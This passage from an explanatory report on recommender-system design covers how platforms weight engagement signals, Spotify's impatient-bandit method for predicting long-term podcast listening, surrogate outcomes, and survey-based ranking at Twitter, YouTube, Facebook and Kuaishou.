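| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |

The learnt reward rose on both platforms, which is impressive because engineers had already tuned the baseline weights by hand. Retention clearly rose only on platform B. The test there used separate weights for each feed in the app, so the finer control may explain the better result, or the platforms may differ in other ways. Retention here means opening the app the next day, so the results don't show whether people stayed for months.

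### Why the best weights for retention are hard to find

Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find the weights that maximise retention. Experiments give trustworthy results but can test very few blends. Trying three values for each of nine weights would mean testing 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. With 6.4 million users per combination, as on platform A, this would take about 126 billion users. Even 6.4 million users were not enough on platform A to show whether retention had gone up or down.

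The tests would also have to run for a long time, because early results can be misleading. Facebook removed several quality terms, including its penalty for clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered and overtook the comparison group's within three months.

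An ordinary A/B test also misses most of how creators respond to a new weight. If the weight leads a political party to post more negative messages, the party posts them to users in both groups, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the change. Platforms can run experiments on creators instead, but these are hard to keep separate from the tests on users.

Logged data avoids the problem of scale. A platform has billions of records of who commented and who came back, so it can estimate the relationship very precisely. The difficulty is that people who comment differ from people who don't. Suppose a platform has 1,000 frequent users and 1,000 occasional ones, and commenting has no effect on whether anyone returns:

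| Group | Share who comment | Share who return next week |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 50% | 90% |
| Occasional users | 10% | 40% |

Of the 600 people who commented, 490 (82%) return, compared with 810 (58%) of the 1,400 who didn't. An analyst who looked only at the totals would conclude that comments bring people back and give them a large weight. Comparing frequent users with each other corrects the error in this example, but the logs don't record everything that matters, such as how much free time someone has that week. Adding more records makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias from these missing factors.

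Assigning each user's weights at random, as ShareChat did, removes this bias but not the noise, so the team couldn't learn from retention directly.

### Balancing value and noise

Milli and colleagues ask what the weights should be if a platform knows how informative and how noisy its prediction of each behaviour is. In their model, two creators compete for one user, and the platform wants to rank the better of their two items first. Each behaviour has a "value-faithfulness", g, which is how much higher its prediction is, on average, for the better item. The prediction also has a variance, σ², because a model trained on limited data makes errors.

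With weights w, the better item leads by Σ wⱼgⱼ on average, and the variance of that lead is 2Σ wⱼ²σⱼ². The probability of ranking it first is

Φ(Σ wⱼgⱼ / √(2Σ wⱼ²σⱼ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero shows that the best weights satisfy

wⱼ ∝ gⱼ/σⱼ²

A signal should get more weight if it separates good items from bad ones, and less if its predictions are noisy. The weight depends on the square of the noise.

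An informative signal may need less weight if it is rare, because the model has few examples to learn from and predicts it less accurately. Suppose predicted follows separate good videos from bad ones twice as well as predicted likes do, so g is 2 for follows and 1 for likes. Suppose also that the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 3 for follows and 1 for likes. The best weight is g divided by the variance of the errors, which gives 2/9, or about 0.22, for follows and 1 for likes.

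| How the platform sets the weights | Likes | Follows | Better video ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes only | 1 | 0 | 76% |
| By value alone | 1 | 2 | 72% |
| By value and noise | 1 | 0.22 | 80% |

A platform that weights follows by their value alone does worse than one that ignores them. More data would shrink the errors and raise the ideal weight for follows. If the standard deviation for follows fell to 1, the platform should weight them by value.

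Differences in units partly explain why X nevertheless gives rare actions large weights. The example puts both signals on a comparable scale, whereas X's formula uses raw probabilities, which are tiny for rare actions. Dividing a signal's predictions by 100 divides g by 100 and σ² by 10,000, so the best weight becomes 100 times larger and the signal's contribution to the score stays the same. A weight of 20 on copied links could therefore be too high or too low, depending on how well X predicts them, which isn't in the configuration file.

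### A test on Facebook reactions

Milli and colleagues tried the formula on about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. For each month of 2017, they calculated weights for the six reactions and used them to rank the next month's most viewed links. They treated a "love" reaction as the standard of value and judged the other reactions by how closely each correlated with it.

Weighting by value alone favoured "love" and "like", while the formula that allowed for noise favoured "love" and "wow". The second set produced more value, by the study's own measure, than either the first set or Facebook's actual five-to-one weights. The links it ranked highest also contained less misinformation and came from better websites, although neither was a goal in the formula.

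The improvement in website quality is the more convincing result, because the quality ratings came from outside experts rather than reactions. Milli and colleagues say they chose "love" as the standard only as an illustration, and a platform could use surveys instead. The formula also has a mismatch of units, because a correlation doesn't depend on how common a reaction is but the variance of a predicted probability does. Likes are by far the most common reaction, so their predictions probably had the largest variance for that reason alone, and the formula may have given likes too little weight. The team reordered past links and did not test the new ranking on live users.

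### Resistance to gaming

The third property in the model is how much effort it takes creators to raise a signal artificially. The best weights for users don't depend on it in this model, though one would expect a platform to put less weight on signals that are easy to game. Raising a signal is equally hard for both creators and they gain equally from moving up, so they put in the same effort and their signals rise by the same amount. The better item ranks first as often as it would if neither creator gamed the signal.

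Creators, however, are worse off, because each spends effort just to keep up with the other. The best weights for them therefore favour signals that are hard to manipulate. Creators waste the least effort when the ranking is either almost certain or almost random, because a little extra effort then rarely changes the outcome.

The result for users assumes that creators are equally good at gaming, so their tricks cancel out, and that the tricks don't change the quality of the items. Both assumptions often fail. Some creators are better at gaming than others, and tricks can make an item worse, as in the earlier game between quality and clickbait. When a party switches to angrier posts and its rivals follow, users see angrier politics even if the order of the posts stays the same.

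X is trying a remedy that doesn't change the general weight on replies. In November 2026, it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. The code describes the reply label as "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post", so a labelled post would lose its points for replies. Mick found that X now looks up these labels for the top 200 candidate posts in each feed, but the public code doesn't include the final switch, so it isn't clear whether the penalty is active yet.

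## Can a system learn from long-term outcomes without waiting for them?

ShareChat's team could not learn its weights from retention because the measure was too noisy. Delay is a separate problem. A click reaches the server within seconds, but it takes weeks to find out whether someone has made a habit of a new podcast. An engineer can reward clicks, which are plentiful but measure the wrong thing, or wait two months to see which habits form and meanwhile recommend new shows with almost no data about them.

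Spotify has dealt with both problems in its podcast recommendations. It chose a long-term reward that is less noisy than retention, then built a Bayesian model that predicts this reward from the first few days of listening.

### Why one recommendation barely moves retention

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, use a deliberately simple model to show why retention is so hard to learn from. Their recommender has two kinds of item. "Chocolate" is more engaging now but slowly lowers the user's satisfaction with the service, and "Kale" does the opposite. Each Kale recommendation adds 1 to a running score p, each Chocolate subtracts 1, and older recommendations gradually fade. Satisfaction is then

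s = 1/(1 + e^(−τp))

where τ sets how fast users learn. Engagement with an item is its appeal multiplied by s.

Suppose Chocolate has an appeal of 8 minutes and Kale has an appeal of 5, τ is 0.1, and the score fades by 10% with each new recommendation. A new user has a satisfaction of 0.5 and would spend 4 minutes on Chocolate or 2.5 on Kale. If the system recommends only Chocolate, satisfaction falls to 0.27 and engagement to about 2.2 minutes per item. If it recommends only Kale, satisfaction rises to 0.73 and engagement to about 3.7 minutes.

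Kale is clearly better in the long run, but the benefit of a single recommendation is hard to detect. Choosing Kale once instead of Chocolate immediately reduces listening time by 1.5 minutes. If the platform recommends Kale from then on, that one choice later adds about 2.3 minutes in total, but never more than a quarter of a minute at a time. Ordinary variation in listening time would hide such small gains.

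### Spotify's score

Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare this task to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. Their solution at Spotify was to credit a recommendation only with later listening to the recommended show. For shows that the user has never tried, the score is

score = P(discovery | impression) × E[active days in the next 60 | discovery]

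A discovery is a first listen, and an active day is any day the person listens to that show, including the day of discovery. The researchers call the two factors "clickiness" and "stickiness". They chose 60 days because it is long enough for a listening habit to appear and short enough to measure in an experiment.

The score has the same form as P(click) × P(satisfied | click), so a show that fewer people try can still rank first if those people keep coming back.

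In a one-week test, Spotify recommended one show to each user in a home-screen banner, then followed their listening for 60 days. The comparison version picked the show the user was most likely to try. Among users whose recommendation could depend on the version, the new score led to 81% more minutes and 32% more active days with the recommended show, although fewer people tried it.

Those gains could have come from people listening less to other podcasts. Maystre and colleagues therefore ran a nine-week test on one row of recommendations and measured podcast listening across the whole app. In week eight, listening was 1.7% higher with the new score. The effect took many weeks to build up, so a short test would have underestimated it.

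The score worked poorly for new shows. Spotify estimated stickiness from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and a recent release had no such listeners. The system therefore gave every recent release the same default stickiness, even if thousands of people had already come back to it day after day.

### The impatient bandit

McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (*Impatient Bandits*, 2023) proposed a way to use those first days of listening. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (*Impatient Bandits*, 2025) expanded the method, proved a mathematical guarantee for it and tested it live.

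Each person who discovers a show has an activity record of 60 daily entries, with a 1 for each day they listened and a 0 for each day they didn't. The reward is the sum of the entries. θ, which was a single unknown success rate in earlier sections, is now a list of 60 unknown rates for each show, giving the share of its discoverers who listen on day 1, day 2 and so on.

The prior for θ comes from shows that have been out long enough to have complete records:

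1. For each past show, calculate the share of listeners who were active on each day.
2. Average these daily shares across shows. This gives the prior mean, μ.
3. Measure how the daily shares vary together from show to show. This gives a table of covariances, Σ (sigma). If shows with many listeners on day 2 also tend to have many on day 30, the entry for those two days is positive.
4. Measure how the days vary together from listener to listener within a show, and average the results. This gives a second table, V.

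The model is then

θ ~ N(μ, Σ) and Y = θ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, V)

where Y is one listener's record and N is a bell curve in 60 dimensions. A record of zeros and ones doesn't look like a bell curve, but an average over many listeners roughly does, and the system only needs to estimate averages.

After a show's release, the algorithm repeats the following steps every day:

1. Collect the entries that have become available. Someone who discovered the show five days ago has five entries so far.
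2. Update the posterior for all 60 rates, including those for days that no listener has reached yet.
3. For each recommendation, draw a full set of 60 rates for every show from its posterior and add them up.
4. Recommend the show with the highest total.

The last two steps are ordinary Thompson sampling. What is new is that the posterior already changes on the second day.

### An example with two days

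Suppose only days 2 and 30 count. Among past shows, on average 20% of discoverers listened on day 2, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between shows. On day 30, an average of 6% listened, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between the two rates is 0.8, so their covariance is 0.8 × 5 × 3 = 12.

A new show gets 400 discoveries, and 28% of these people return on day 2. With 400 people, the random error in that share has a standard deviation of about 2 points, or a variance of 4. The update moves each estimate by a fraction of the surprise, which is 28 − 20 = 8 points:

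Day 2: 20 + 25/(25 + 4) × 8 = 26.9%

Day 30: 6 + 12/(25 + 4) × 8 = 9.3%

The day-30 estimate has risen by half although day 30 is still four weeks away. Here are the means and standard deviations, with a last column for a show that had so many listeners that its day-2 rate was known to be exactly 28%:

| | Before release | 400 listeners | Unlimited listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 20% ± 5 | 26.9% ± 1.9 | 28% ± 0 |
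| Day 30 | 6% ± 3 | 9.3% ± 2.0 | 9.8% ± 1.8 |
| Active days, total | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.02 |

Suppose the best established show has a total of 0.33, known almost exactly. A draw for the new show would beat that total about 18% of the time before release and about 84% of the time after one day of data.

Waiting is the only way to reduce the uncertainty about day 30 below 1.8 points. Adding more listeners cannot do it, because two shows with the same day-2 rate may still retain their listeners differently later.

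If the correlation were zero, the day-30 estimate would stay at 6%, however many people came back on day 2. The method therefore depends on early listening being informative. McDonald and colleagues calculated that at Spotify, the first eight days of a show's average record explained half of the variation in stickiness between shows, and the first month explained 95%. The show's category was much less useful, because stickiness varied more within categories than between them.

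### The value of progressive feedback

Zhang and colleagues call this kind of information "progressive feedback" and measure its value by how much it reduces uncertainty about a show's true average reward. They compare two situations. In one, the system can see only the records that are complete. In the other, it can also see the unfinished ones. The value of progressive feedback (VoPF) is the mutual information

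VoPF = I(average reward; all records so far | complete records only)

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With bell curves, the formula reduces to

VoPF = ½ ln(variance without unfinished records / variance with them)

In the two-day example, the variance of the total falls from 58 to 10.8 (in squared percentage points), so the VoPF is ½ ln(58/10.8) = 0.84. The VoPF would be zero if early listening gave no information about the total.

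The quantity appears in a guarantee about regret. With K shows, the average regret per user on a given day is at most

e^(−VoPF) × σ√(2K ln K / (σ²/v + n))

plus a small rounding error. Here σ² is the variance of the reward between listeners, v is its variance between shows, and n is the number of users whose records are complete. The proof covers a version that fixes each show's share of the day's users instead of drawing separately for each user.

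For the first two months, n is zero, so the second factor stays the same however many recommendations the platform makes each day, and only the first factor can lower the limit. With a VoPF of 0.84, the first factor is e^(−0.84) = 0.43, which cuts the limit on regret by more than half before any record is complete. In simulations with invented data, Zhang and colleagues found that the measured benefit of early feedback closely followed the VoPF.

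### A simulation with 200 podcasts

The researchers then tested the algorithm on real listening records. They fitted the prior to 200 shows released on Spotify in late 2021 and ran the bandit on 200 others from early 2022. The data covered 8.77 million activity records. Each time the algorithm picked a show, the simulation drew a random listener's record for that show and revealed it to the algorithm one day at a time. Every record came from someone who had already tried the show, so the simulation tested stickiness but not clickiness.

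Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of Thompson sampling that used the same fitted prior. The first was the impatient bandit, and the second waited for complete records. The third used only day 2, rewarding shows whose listeners returned the next day. The fourth, an "oracle", received all 60 days of data immediately.

The impatient bandit did only slightly worse than the oracle and had much less regret than the version that waited. The next-day version soon settled on a few shows that brought people back on day 2 but were not the best over two months, and more data only reinforced that choice. In the 2023 experiments, the next-day version kept up with the impatient bandit for about a month, but in the 2025 experiments it did no better than the version that waited before complete records began to arrive at day 60.

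When the team replaced the fitted prior with an uninformative one, the gain disappeared, and the algorithm did about as badly as one that waited for the long-term outcome. The uninformative prior treated the 60 days as unrelated, so the algorithm couldn't use a busy first week to predict the second. This prior also had the wrong mean and the wrong amount of noise, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from ignoring the correlations between days.

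Not waiting also helped a lot in a simulation where the catalogue kept changing. The platform had 60 shows at a time and replaced the oldest one every day, so a new show stayed for 60 days and left just as its first complete records arrived. Over 340 days, the impatient bandit had less than half the regret of either the delayed version or the next-day version. The simulation was harsher than real life, where good podcasts remain available for years, but real platforms do keep adding new shows.

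### The live test

Spotify tested the new stickiness estimates for two months on a home-page shelf called "Shows you might like", in an A/B test involving hundreds of millions of users. The shelf contains up to 20 shows that the user has never listened to. Both versions drew candidates from the same process and used the same prediction of discovery. The control version waited 60 days to estimate a show's stickiness, while the new version updated its estimate from unfinished records and also estimated how stickiness depends on a listener's tastes.

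| Change from the control version | Recent shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | +2.15% | −0.02% |
| Discoveries per impression | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| 60-day active days per impression | over +50% | +7% |
| 60-day minutes per impression | over +50% | over +10% |

The new version showed recent releases about as often as before, but it chose different ones and matched them to different people. Looking back six months later, the researchers found that it had moved impressions from the less sticky recent shows to the stickiest ones.

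The rise in discoveries of recent shows is harder to explain, since both versions predicted discovery in the same way. Perhaps the people most likely to stay with a show were also more likely to try it. The increase in discoveries accounts for much of the gain in listening. If discoveries rose by 30% and active days by 50%, active days per discovery rose by about 15% (1.5/1.3).

Across all shows, people tried slightly fewer podcasts but listened to them on more days. As in Spotify's earlier tests, the long-term gain came with a small short-term loss, so a team that judged the test by discoveries alone would have rejected the change.

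These are strong results, and Spotify later used the method to recommend podcasts to hundreds of millions of listeners. But the live test covered only part of the impatient bandit. It ranked shows by the average of each posterior instead of a random draw, so it did no deliberate exploration. Zhang and colleagues say exploration was not a priority for the teams they worked with. The test therefore supports the Bayesian predictions, but the evidence for combining them with Thompson sampling comes from the simulations.

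A system that ranks shows by their averages can stop recommending a good one after an unlucky start, as the greedy system did with its third arm in the first section. The risk is probably smaller at Spotify than on a platform where all the data come from one shelf, because people also find podcasts through search and other parts of the app, and the model learns from those discoveries too.

The reported measures also count only listening that began with a click on the shelf, so they can't show whether people spent more time on podcasts overall or replaced one podcast with another. The 1.7% rise in total podcast listening in the earlier test is better evidence on that point, although that test used the 60-day score rather than the faster estimates.

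### Treating early signals as perfect stand-ins

A simpler approach is to predict the long-term outcome from short-term ones and treat the prediction as the outcome. Economists call such a prediction a surrogate index. Zhang and colleagues contrast their method with a system by Jeremy Yang and colleagues, which used Thompson sampling on a surrogate index to help a newspaper keep its subscribers.

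*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind the method. Surrogacy means that, among people with the same short-term outcomes, the long-term outcome does not depend on which version they received. Comparability means that the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in the new experiment as in the past data.

In the two-day example, surrogacy would mean that every show with a day-2 rate of 28% has the same day-30 rate, 9.8%. A system that assumed this would treat the new show's total of 0.378 as certain, and would never recommend it again if an established show had a total of 0.39. The impatient bandit allows for a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the new show would win about a quarter of the draws. The bandit would also correct its estimate on day 30.

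Short-term stand-ins can still work well for deciding which changes to launch. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked back at 200 A/B tests at Netflix. They predicted each test's 63-day result from its first 14 days and reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because most of the changes had no significant effect at either point and the first 14 days are part of the 63.

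The index identified 65% of the changes that were significantly better after 63 days. Of the changes it would have led Netflix to launch, 79% were significantly better in the 63-day test and none were significantly harmful. To make up for the successes the index missed, Netflix would need to run about 1.54 times as many tests (1/0.65), but two-week tests would in theory let it run up to four times as many.

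*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experience from a workshop with staff from 15 platforms. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run, and that it is often hard to find a better predictor of a long-term metric than its own early value. They saw content quality as one of the exceptions, as in the Facebook clickbait and YouTube "trashy" video tests described earlier. In another example, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's results worse. People at first worked harder to refine their searches, which would look like higher engagement, but gradually came back less often.

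Exceptions about quality matter a great deal for a reward signal, because a recommender trained on a short-term stand-in will learn to do whatever raises it. One participant gave the example of a company that finds that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

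A podcast's early listening could also be a poor guide to its long-term listening if it released an episode every day for a week and then one a month. At first it would look like a show that keeps its listeners. Both the impatient bandit and a fixed index based on the first week would overrate it, but the bandit would stop doing so once data from later days arrived.

### A good predictor can still pick the worst option

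A short-term signal can predict the goal for individual people and still mislead a recommender about which item to choose. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, demonstrated this at Thumbtack, an online marketplace that sends its users push notifications. In a simulation, they built a proxy by taking the true outcome and adding a boost that depended on the message, with the biggest boost for the worst message. For individual users, the correlation between proxy and outcome was 0.77. But the message with the highest average proxy had the lowest average outcome, so a system that maximised the proxy did 50% worse than choosing messages at random.

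With clickbait, people who open a message may be more likely to buy than people who don't, whichever message they receive, even if the message with the most opens leads to the fewest purchases. Lee and colleagues recommend comparing the averages for each message, as well as checking the correlation across users, before using a proxy.

The impatient bandit models these two relationships separately. The table V describes how results on different days vary together among listeners to the same show, and Σ describes how they vary together across shows. Σ lets the model raise its forecast for a whole show after a good second day. Pooling all listeners and fitting one prediction would mix the two relationships.

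In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues at Pinterest (2026) found that the relationship between clicks and a lasting rise in activity could be positive or negative, depending on how clicks were compared. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. When they compared clicks with a person's own past levels, more clicking went with a later rise in activity. But people click more on busier days simply because they see more, and when the team compared clicks per impression instead, the relationship was negative. Saving images and exploring related ones had a positive relationship with later activity in both comparisons.

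Pinterest rewards a recommendation for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, giving less credit to later actions. It also treats opening an image for less than a second as a bad sign. Wang and colleagues report that this approach improved engagement and retention in live tests. An earlier Pinterest paper, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), reports that predicting which images people would save and return to also improved retention in an experiment on 24 million users.

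These rewards arrive within minutes or hours, much sooner than Spotify's, and using them doesn't require a model of a 60-day record. But the analysis behind Pinterest's choice is observational, so the live tests are better evidence that the rewards help.

### Sixty days of listening is still engagement

Spotify's reward covers a longer period than a click or a minute of listening, but it is still based only on behaviour. It doesn't distinguish a show that someone looks forward to from one they put on out of habit, and it doesn't measure whether people who keep coming back are better off. In Mladenov and colleagues' terms, a Chocolate podcast with loyal listeners would score highly even if it slowly put those listeners off the rest of the app, because the score counts only listening to the podcast itself.

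Counting active days also favours shows that publish often. Over 60 days, someone who plays every episode on its release day has 60 active days with a daily news bulletin but about nine with a weekly podcast, unless they also listen to old episodes. With equal clickiness, the bulletin would rank higher even if both shows' listeners were equally devoted, much as ranking by seconds watched favours long videos. Counting minutes would shift the advantage towards podcasts with long episodes.

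## Do these signals track what users say they want?

Clicks, watch time and 60 days of listening all record what people do. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. The two can differ. Cristos Goodrow, writing for YouTube in 2021, admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. A recommender that learned only from his watch time would have offered him more random videos.

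### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host with a bowl of potato chips. If a guest empties the bowl, the host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it, while the guest is hoping the host will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would be a safer guess. The host can't tell from how much guests eat whether they want the bowl refilled.

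In their model, each user has two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the user really wants. A session works like this:

1. System 2 decides whether to open the app, knowing that system 1 may make the session longer than it would like.
2. The user consumes an item. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead.
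3. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it but still cost W.
4. With probability p, the item appeals to system 1 and the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 chooses, and it leaves if it has lost interest.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items while system 2 is interested and another p/(1 − p) after that. The expected length of a session and its value to system 2 are therefore

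length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the user doesn't open the app. Suppose v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items wanted | Items not wanted | Session length | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
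| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Session length doubles from 5 items to 10 in both the second row and the last, but the value of the session doubles in the second row and falls to zero in the last. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish the two cases.

If p rose to 0.9, the value would be 5 − 9 = −4 and the user would stop visiting. Engagement would climb steadily as p rose and then suddenly disappear, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to quitting "cold turkey". They prove that when a platform can change only the moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a value of zero.

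In practice, moreish videos are often more enjoyable too. Suppose that v = 2 + p. As p rises, the value of a session first increases from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, while its length grows from 5 items to 6.2. Sessions then keep getting longer, up to 14.5 items, while their value falls to zero. More watch time therefore indicates a more valuable session only up to about 6.2 items.

The platform wouldn't get much warning from retention either. In this model, people keep opening the app as long as a visit is worth anything to them, so the number of visitors stays the same until that value reaches zero. The model also assumes that people correctly predict how long they will stay. Those who underestimate it could keep coming back to sessions that make them worse off.

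In the model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. It still fails because it observes how long they stay, but not how much they benefit. To distinguish content users value from content they just find hard to stop consuming, the platform needs information from outside the behaviour log, and the simplest way to get it is to ask users.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 American Twitter users about the tweets in their own feeds in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without being told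 which feed each came from. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions its author expressed and how it made them feel.

The chronological feed is a useful comparison because it shows tweets from accounts that users chose to follow. If engagement ranking had shown angry tweets only because people follow angry accounts, the tweets in both feeds would have been equally angry.

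They weren't. The figures below show how far the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the engagement feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading them (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08).

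Engagement ranking was slightly better than chronological order at showing people what they said they wanted, but worse for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So for political tweets, time spent and stated preferences favored different rankings.

Both differences in stated preference are small, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study also looked at only one point in time. If engagement ranking had already led people to write angrier tweets, the chronological feed would contain them too, and the comparison would understate the effect.

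Facebook saw a similar conflict. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Cunningham and colleagues also quote a 2020 internal analysis in which the posts with the widest reach were less likely than average to be rated "good for the world" and more likely to be rated "bad for the world".

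Goodrow disagreed about YouTube, saying he had seen no evidence that such "borderline" content was more engaging there on average. As an example, he said that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than other videos. But YouTube had been demoting borderline videos since 2019, so their low view counts in 2021 are weak evidence of how engaging they would have been without the demotion.

### Ranking by what people say they want

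Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, −1 if the reader did not, and 0 if the reader was indifferent, then kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

However, the drop in hostility was one-sided. The new feed removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Reading the new feed also didn't significantly improve people's feelings about the two sides compared with reading the engagement feed.

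Many tweets had equal scores. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, sharply reduced hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side. This rule adds a judgement about what is good for political debate, which readers' answers alone did not supply.

There were only twenty tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so few may have been civil tweets from the other side. A platform has a much larger pool. But the researchers knew how each person had rated every tweet, while a platform has to predict most of the ratings.

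### Engagement ranking does keep people on the service

Experiments that replace engagement ranking with a mostly chronological feed consistently reduce use. Cunningham and colleagues collected these results:

| Platform | Effect of the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 3% less time after 10 days, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 20% less time on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | 10% less time on average over three months |
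| Twitter, group begun in 2016 | About 38% fewer impressions per day |

Staff from several platforms said that retention fell too, and that the losses lasted for months or years. But these experiments compare chronological order with a platform's complete ranking system, which includes quality scores and other terms besides predicted engagement. They don't show how much of the benefit comes from predicted engagement alone.

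In 2020, the chronological feeds raised the share of impressions from "untrustworthy" sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This is probably because sorting posts by date removed not only the engagement predictions but also the quality scores, which had provided much of the protection against bad sources.

Two longer tests, mentioned earlier, measured the effect of quality scores directly. Facebook turned off several of these scores, and YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. In both cases, people used the lower-quality feed more in the short run but less in the long run. The scores for clickbait and for pages stuffed with ads made the most difference at Facebook. Goodrow later put YouTube's gain in watch time from the demotion at 0.5% over two and a half months.

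Facebook's results come from leaked documents and a book, and YouTube's come from one of its executives, so outsiders can't check the details. Still, both companies found the same reversal. People seem to click on poor content for a while and then lose interest in the service, as in the model with Chocolate and Kale. A two-week test of engagement would have favoured the worse feed at both companies. Even the longer tests measured activity rather than whether people were more satisfied.

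### Valued watch time

YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012 and later began asking viewers to rate individual videos from one to five stars. Only videos rated four or five stars count towards what the company calls "valued watchtime". If two people watch a 20-minute video to the end, and one rates it five stars and the other rates it two, the video has 40 minutes of watch time but only 20 minutes of valued watchtime.

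Most viewers never see a survey, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict how everyone else would respond. It keeps some answers out of training to check the predictions, but hasn't said how accurate they are.

YouTube has also learned things from surveys that are hard to see in its logs. According to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, viewers complained of seeing the same recommendation too often, and the company tested hard limits on repeats. The director, Beaupré, also said that the weight of each signal varies. Time spent may matter more on a television, and a like may be more informative on a phone, where the button is easier to press.

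At the 2024 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organised, five of the seven platforms said they already used item-level surveys, which ask about one specific item. One platform reported that its predictions of people's survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers.

That is low. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, such a model picks the item a user would rate higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is more useful when there are many candidates, because the 1% with the highest predictions would have true ratings about half a standard deviation above average. Predicted answers can therefore improve a feed even though they are often wrong about individual videos.

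In 2020, Facebook tested ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to the question of whether a post was "worth your time." The change reduced views of misinformation by 12% over 15 days.

### Newer systems that learn from surveys

Facebook Reels now asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules identified a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A small model trained on the survey answers raised this precision to 63.2%. The model's inputs are the main ranker's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like. Reels modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and moves those with low predicted interest down.

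Li and colleagues describe a different approach at Kuaishou, where a one-tap questionnaire asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" The answers are so rare that ordinary training would drown them out. The team therefore dealt with them separately:

1. A small set of extra parameters learns only from the questionnaire, so the flood of clicks and watch times can't overwrite it.
2. The main model receives what these parameters have learned as an additional input.
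3. For pairs of videos with different answers, a further training term pushes the main model to score the satisfying one higher.
4. The main model alone then ranks the videos.

Meta's live test covered more than 10 million users, and Kuaishou's ran for seven days in two parts of its service.

| | Favourable answers | Unfavourable answers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels | +5.4% | −6.8% | Total engagement +5.2% |
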